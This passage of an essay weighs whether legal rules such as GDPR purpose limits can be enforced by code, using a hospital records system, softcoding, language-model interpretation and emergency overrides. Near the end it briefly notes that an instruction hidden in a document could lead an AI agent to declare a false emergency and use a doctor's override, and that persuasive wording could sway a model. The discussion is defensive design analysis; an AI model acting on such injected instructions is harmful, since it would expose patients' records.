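Critics doubt that a legal rule can be faithfully converted into a program. In 2014, the Dutch legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued that privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded. Koops had used purpose limitation as a test case in 2011.

The argument is that legal terms such as "compatible" are open-textured, meaning that their wording does not settle every case, and that applying them takes judgment about the circumstances. But a program applies conditions that somebody fixed in advance. If all this is true, the program enforces one person's reading of the rule and gives wrong answers wherever that reading does not fit.

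Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (2021), provide evidence for the first premise from a project that built a prototype toy robot. The robot roams a family's home, takes a picture every few seconds, and stops to play a song when it recognises a child. Processing those pictures lawfully requires one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest". The GDPR does not rank these grounds, but a program has to check them in some order.

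Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues suggest an order in which a robot could check the legal grounds for processing data, starting with legal obligations and ending with consent. They warn that developers would be inventing any such order themselves, and that it may lead the robot to rely on the wrong ground. The Greek data protection authority fined a company €150,000 for making that mistake when it asked employees to consent to processing that had a different legal ground.

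The second premise is also true of much of the GDPR. An organisation that relies on a legitimate interest must show that the interest is legitimate, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the effects on people do not outweigh it. Authorities disagree even about which interests are legitimate. The Dutch regulator held that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate, and a court rejected that view in 2020. A program based on the regulator's reading would have blocked uses that the court considered lawful. The compatibility test for a new purpose is just as open to interpretation. Whether the hospital could have someone count errors in its discharge letters depended on who counted them and for what purpose.

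But both premises fail for many other rules. A team in the New Zealand government turned a law that gives low-income homeowners a rebate on their property taxes into a working program. The law suited code because eligibility depends on facts and officials repeat the same process for every applicant. The rule "Delete working copies after 30 days" also suits code, since a program needs only a date and a list of files to apply it. Grimmelmann thinks software works well for regulating online auctions and stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and well understood.

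The translation argument is therefore strong against code that claims to enforce "only for treatment" but weak against code that enforces "one record at a time". Hospitals can avoid much of the objection by stating which of the two rules their systems enforce.

The third premise is true, but it does not distinguish programs from people as clearly as it seems to, because a staff manual also fixes one reading of a rule in advance. However, a nurse who notices that the manual gives an absurd result in a particular case can telephone someone, or act against the manual and explain why, while a program just refuses the request.

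### Rules that change without a new program

One reply to the third premise is to keep the rules outside the program. Attribute-based systems already do this at the decision point. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose a more open version called softcoding, in which the program loads the rules while it runs from public documents that both people and machines can read.

Their design needs a general description of the legal principles, information about the current situation, criteria for applying the principles to it, and a way for the system to change its behaviour accordingly. Suppose a family takes the toy robot from France, where children can consent for themselves at 15, to Belgium, where they can do so at 13. The robot detects its new location, loads the Belgian age and asks a 14-year-old, rather than the parents, for consent. A robot with the French age written into its program would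 need new software to do the same.

The hospital could benefit in the same way if a regulator published its list of compatible purposes in machine-readable form, as the UK could do with the list in its 2025 act. The hospital's decision point could then apply a new entry on the day it took effect.

Softcoding shortens the time a system spends applying an outdated interpretation of a rule. It does not address the first two premises, and Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues concede that it does not by itself keep assumptions and generalisations out of the code. Between updates, the system still applies one interpretation to every case, including a case that later leads a court to reject that interpretation.

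With softcoding, a mistake in the published rules would also reach every hospital that loads them as quickly as a correction would. Grimmelmann warns that software fails more suddenly than other kinds of regulation, and that no person reviews its unintended consequences as they occur. The hospital could test each new version before applying it, but would then lose some of softcoding's speed.

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues would also let users replace the standard rules with their own. That may suit a family that owns a toy robot, but the marketing office is also a user of the hospital's system and should not be able to choose its own definition of treatment. Their proposal to let outsiders read the rules is more useful for the hospital. A patients' group could then discover that the system counts a reminder about a paid vaccination as treatment, and object.

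### Language models that interpret rules

A language model can apply a term such as "compatible" without anybody first turning it into a fixed condition. Given the GDPR's five factors and a description of the hospital's quality audit, a current model could discuss each factor and reach a verdict. It might well correctly give a different answer if a supplier did the audit to improve its product. The translation argument is much weaker if machines can apply a legal standard to a case that its drafters did not foresee.

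But the model's decision depends on the description, and the person who wants the data usually writes it. A supplier can call its product development "quality assurance". The same description can also mislead a human official, but the official may know the supplier or ask to see the contract. A model could check only if the hospital gave it the means.

People also need to predict how a rule will apply to them. A small change in wording may change a model's decision on the same request, and a new version of the model may apply the rule differently even though nobody decided to change the rule. If the hospital kept the same version and made its answers repeatable, it would again have a fixed reading of the law, but one that nobody had written down.

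The remaining difficulty is authority. A court's interpretation of a rule settles a dispute because the law gives courts that power, and the court must justify its interpretation publicly. Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, objects that systems trained on data can predict a legal outcome without giving arguments for it. Language models do produce arguments, but these may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Even a sound argument from a model has no legal force unless someone with authority adopts it.

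A hospital could still use a model to sort requests. The fixed rules would decide first, and the model would send doubtful cases to the hospital's data protection officer. The model should only be able to refuse or refer a request, never to grant one that the fixed rules deny. Otherwise, people could get around the policy by wording their requests persuasively.

### Rules that nobody can break

Suppose that a program could apply the treatment rule perfectly. Some legal theorists would still object to a system that makes breaking it impossible.

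Hildebrandt uses "legal by design" for systems that translate legal norms into code so that compliance becomes automatic. She considers the phrase a contradiction in terms because she follows Roger Brownsword, another legal theorist, in holding that law assumes people can disobey it. A rule that nobody can disobey is, in her words, "not law but discipline or administration".

*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) describes Brownsword's example of a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. If a sign told drivers to stay on the path, they could still decide to ignore it for a good reason, such as reaching an injured player on the green. The controlled cart removes that choice. On Brownsword's account, drivers then learn only what they can do, not what they ought to do.

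The legal objections to enforcing rules by code do not all carry the same weight. People lose the chance to disobey a rule, to contest it before it affects them, and to make an exception. The people who write the code may also have no authority to make rules for others.

#### Disobedience and exceptions

The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose example Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues discuss, imagines a car that stops automatically at red lights. It affects three drivers differently:

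- A criminal who wants to drive through the light and hurt someone can still find another way to do harm.
- A driver who usually obeys but sometimes gives in to temptation now always stops, and gets no credit for it.
- A good Samaritan who wants to cross on red to help somebody in an emergency has to find other means.

Few people would mind that the first two drivers lost their opportunities. The third driver's case is serious because the car causes the kind of harm that traffic rules exist to prevent. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues add that societies change their rules partly because some people openly break them, and that perfect enforcement would cut this process short.

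Ződi and Bódig reply that code moves duties to the people who design, own and run the system, rather than abolishing them. They also point out that modern states already control much conduct in advance, through detailed safety standards for buildings, vehicles and industrial processes.

That reply is persuasive for the marketing rule. An employee who cannot open patient records loses the chance to break the rule, but breaking it would have served the hospital's profit at the patients' expense. A locked medicine cabinet restricts staff in the same way, and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs them. The reply is less persuasive about exceptions, because a missing exception may harm the patient the rule was meant to protect.

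The objection also concerns people, not software. Hildebrandt (2011) insists in *Technologische en juridische normativiteit* that legal subjects are not mere objects of regulation. An AI agent is not a legal subject. If the hospital prevents an agent from searching its records but a doctor can still search them by hand, nobody loses the freedom to disobey.

#### Contesting a refusal

Legal rules often take effect only when somebody invokes them, so two parties can ignore a rule that neither cares about. Grimmelmann points out that they cannot ignore software in this way and can at best try to undo what it has done. People may also be unable to find out what the software permits. For example, a doctor who sees only "access denied" cannot tell whether she has broken a rule or a clerk has forgotten to update the ward list.

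Hildebrandt proposes "legal protection by design" as an alternative to "legal by design", which tries to make compliance automatic. Under her approach, engineers build systems that outsiders can test, so that people can contest the results, and add procedural checks as default settings. Her examples are the requirements for human oversight and logs in the AI Act, which was still a proposal when she wrote.

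The hospital's system would have to show the doctor which rule and attribute caused a refusal, such as "you are not on the list of doctors treating this patient". It would log the decision, and somebody with the power to reverse it would hear the doctor's appeal. Patients need similar ways to challenge access that the system wrongly grants. Hahn and Alva suggest receipts that show which data an agent used for a task, and a control that lets users ask why.

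These measures address the objection about contesting decisions when there is time for an appeal, but they do not help someone who needs an answer within minutes.

#### The authority to write the rule

A programmer who defines "treating a patient" as "being on the ward list" determines which doctors may read the patient's record. In her 2011 article, Hildebrandt largely agrees with Leenes that techno-regulation threatens to merge making rules, which is the legislature's task, with administering them.

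In 2008, the American law professor Danielle Citron reported that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One of them ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. No legislature had passed these rules, and the people they affected had no chance to comment on them. Citron proposed safeguards that included audit trails, and wanted officials who hear appeals to explain how much they had relied on the computer.

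Developers of AI models have even less public authority than a state's contractors. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls government by contract undemocratic and warns that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the company's limits. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) describes regulation by contract as flexible but inadequate. Both criticisms apply at least as strongly to limits in code. A developer can change a filter without telling its customers, who could compare the old and new wording of a contract.

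Technical safeguards may also affect which laws a society considers. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that people who judge them only by their stated aim of protecting people may overlook other policy remedies. It does not claim that the safeguards fail to protect anyone.

The objection about authority is a good reason for legislatures to set the important limits and for companies to publish how they apply them, but a weaker reason not to enforce those limits technically. *On Software Regulation* (Wagner, 2005) treats code and law as complements. It argues that people turn to technology where the law gives them no right, and have less incentive to do so as their rights increase. If patients had an effective legal remedy against a hospital that misused their records, there would be less pressure to block every doubtful request in advance.

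### An emergency that the policy forbids

At three in the morning, an ambulance brings an unconscious man with a head injury to the hospital. He has no identification, but a fresh dressing on his knee has the hospital's name on it. Patients often take blood thinners after knee surgery. These drugs can make bleeding in the brain much more dangerous, so the emergency doctor needs to find out whether he is taking one.

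She declares an emergency. The hospital's policy then lets her open one record, but she does not know whose record she needs. She asks the system to list all men of about sixty who went home after a knee operation in the past two weeks. No rule permits a search, so the enforcement point blocks the request.

The search would have been for treatment, so the refusal contradicts the rule the policy was supposed to apply. Whoever wrote the policy had planned for emergencies but expected the doctor to know the patient's name. The case illustrates the translation argument. Softcoding would let an administrator correct the policy, but probably not until morning. A language model might recognise that the request is for treatment, but a marketing employee with a borrowed login could give the same explanation.

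The hospital could handle such requests in three ways:

| | Hard block | Override with later review | Contractual duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency doctor's search | Refused | Goes through once she gives a reason | Goes through |
| The same search by a marketing employee with a doctor's login | Refused | Goes through, but a reviewer may discover it | Goes through, and perhaps nobody notices |
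| Who bears the cost of a wrong decision | The unconscious man | The patients on the list | The patients on the list, who are less likely to find out |

The hard block is the worst choice here, because the man could die before anyone hears an appeal. The contractual duty serves him as well as the override does and costs nothing to build, but it protects the other patients only as far as staff keep their promises.

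An override lets the doctor depart from the ordinary rule, but the doctor has to answer for doing so. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues regard both the freedom to act and exposure to the consequences as necessary for moral agency. The policy still prevents the search for staff who are not allowed to use the override, but for those who are, it only finds breaches afterwards.

#### Keeping the exception exceptional

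Overrides can become routine. In 2006, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on overrides, and found that staff used them too often for them to count as exceptions. The logs were so large, and the reasons staff recorded so uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit the logs for misuse.

If reviewing each override takes 15 minutes, 40 overrides a month need 10 hours of a reviewer's time, while 4,000 need 1,000 hours. If a hospital cannot pay for those hours, the limit is still only a contractual duty, and the software just adds a button for staff to press.

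The hospital can keep the number down by narrowing the override. It might be open only to clinical staff and last for 15 minutes. The search could return at most 20 names, with no way to export them. The doctor would have to write the reason in her own words, and the system would alert a duty manager at once. Someone outside her department would then review the case within 30 days, because the hospital's own rule is to delete the log after that. The hospital could also tell the patients on the list that a doctor had seen their names.

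Some blocks need no override, because an emergency is unlikely to require giving the marketing office a list of diagnoses or having an agent send every patient's record to an outside address. The agent should not be able to use the doctor's override, because an instruction hidden in a document could tell it to declare an emergency, and it would not have to answer for the result. It can instead ask the doctor, who decides under her own name.

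The hospital can offer an override only for controls it runs itself. If a hosted model's filter blocks a doctor's question about a dangerous toxin, only the developer can let the request through, and its approval process is unlikely to finish overnight. The developer can partly compensate by giving a limited answer instead of none, as Anthropic did when it passed blocked biology questions to a less capable model. The hospital should also keep a way to reach the records and a human expert without the model.

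Reviews can improve the policy as well as catch misuse. Røstad and Edsberg noted that the informative reasons in the logs showed which needs the ordinary rules did not cover. If the reviewer finds several justified searches for unidentified patients, the hospital can add a rule that permits them, so doctors will no longer need an override.
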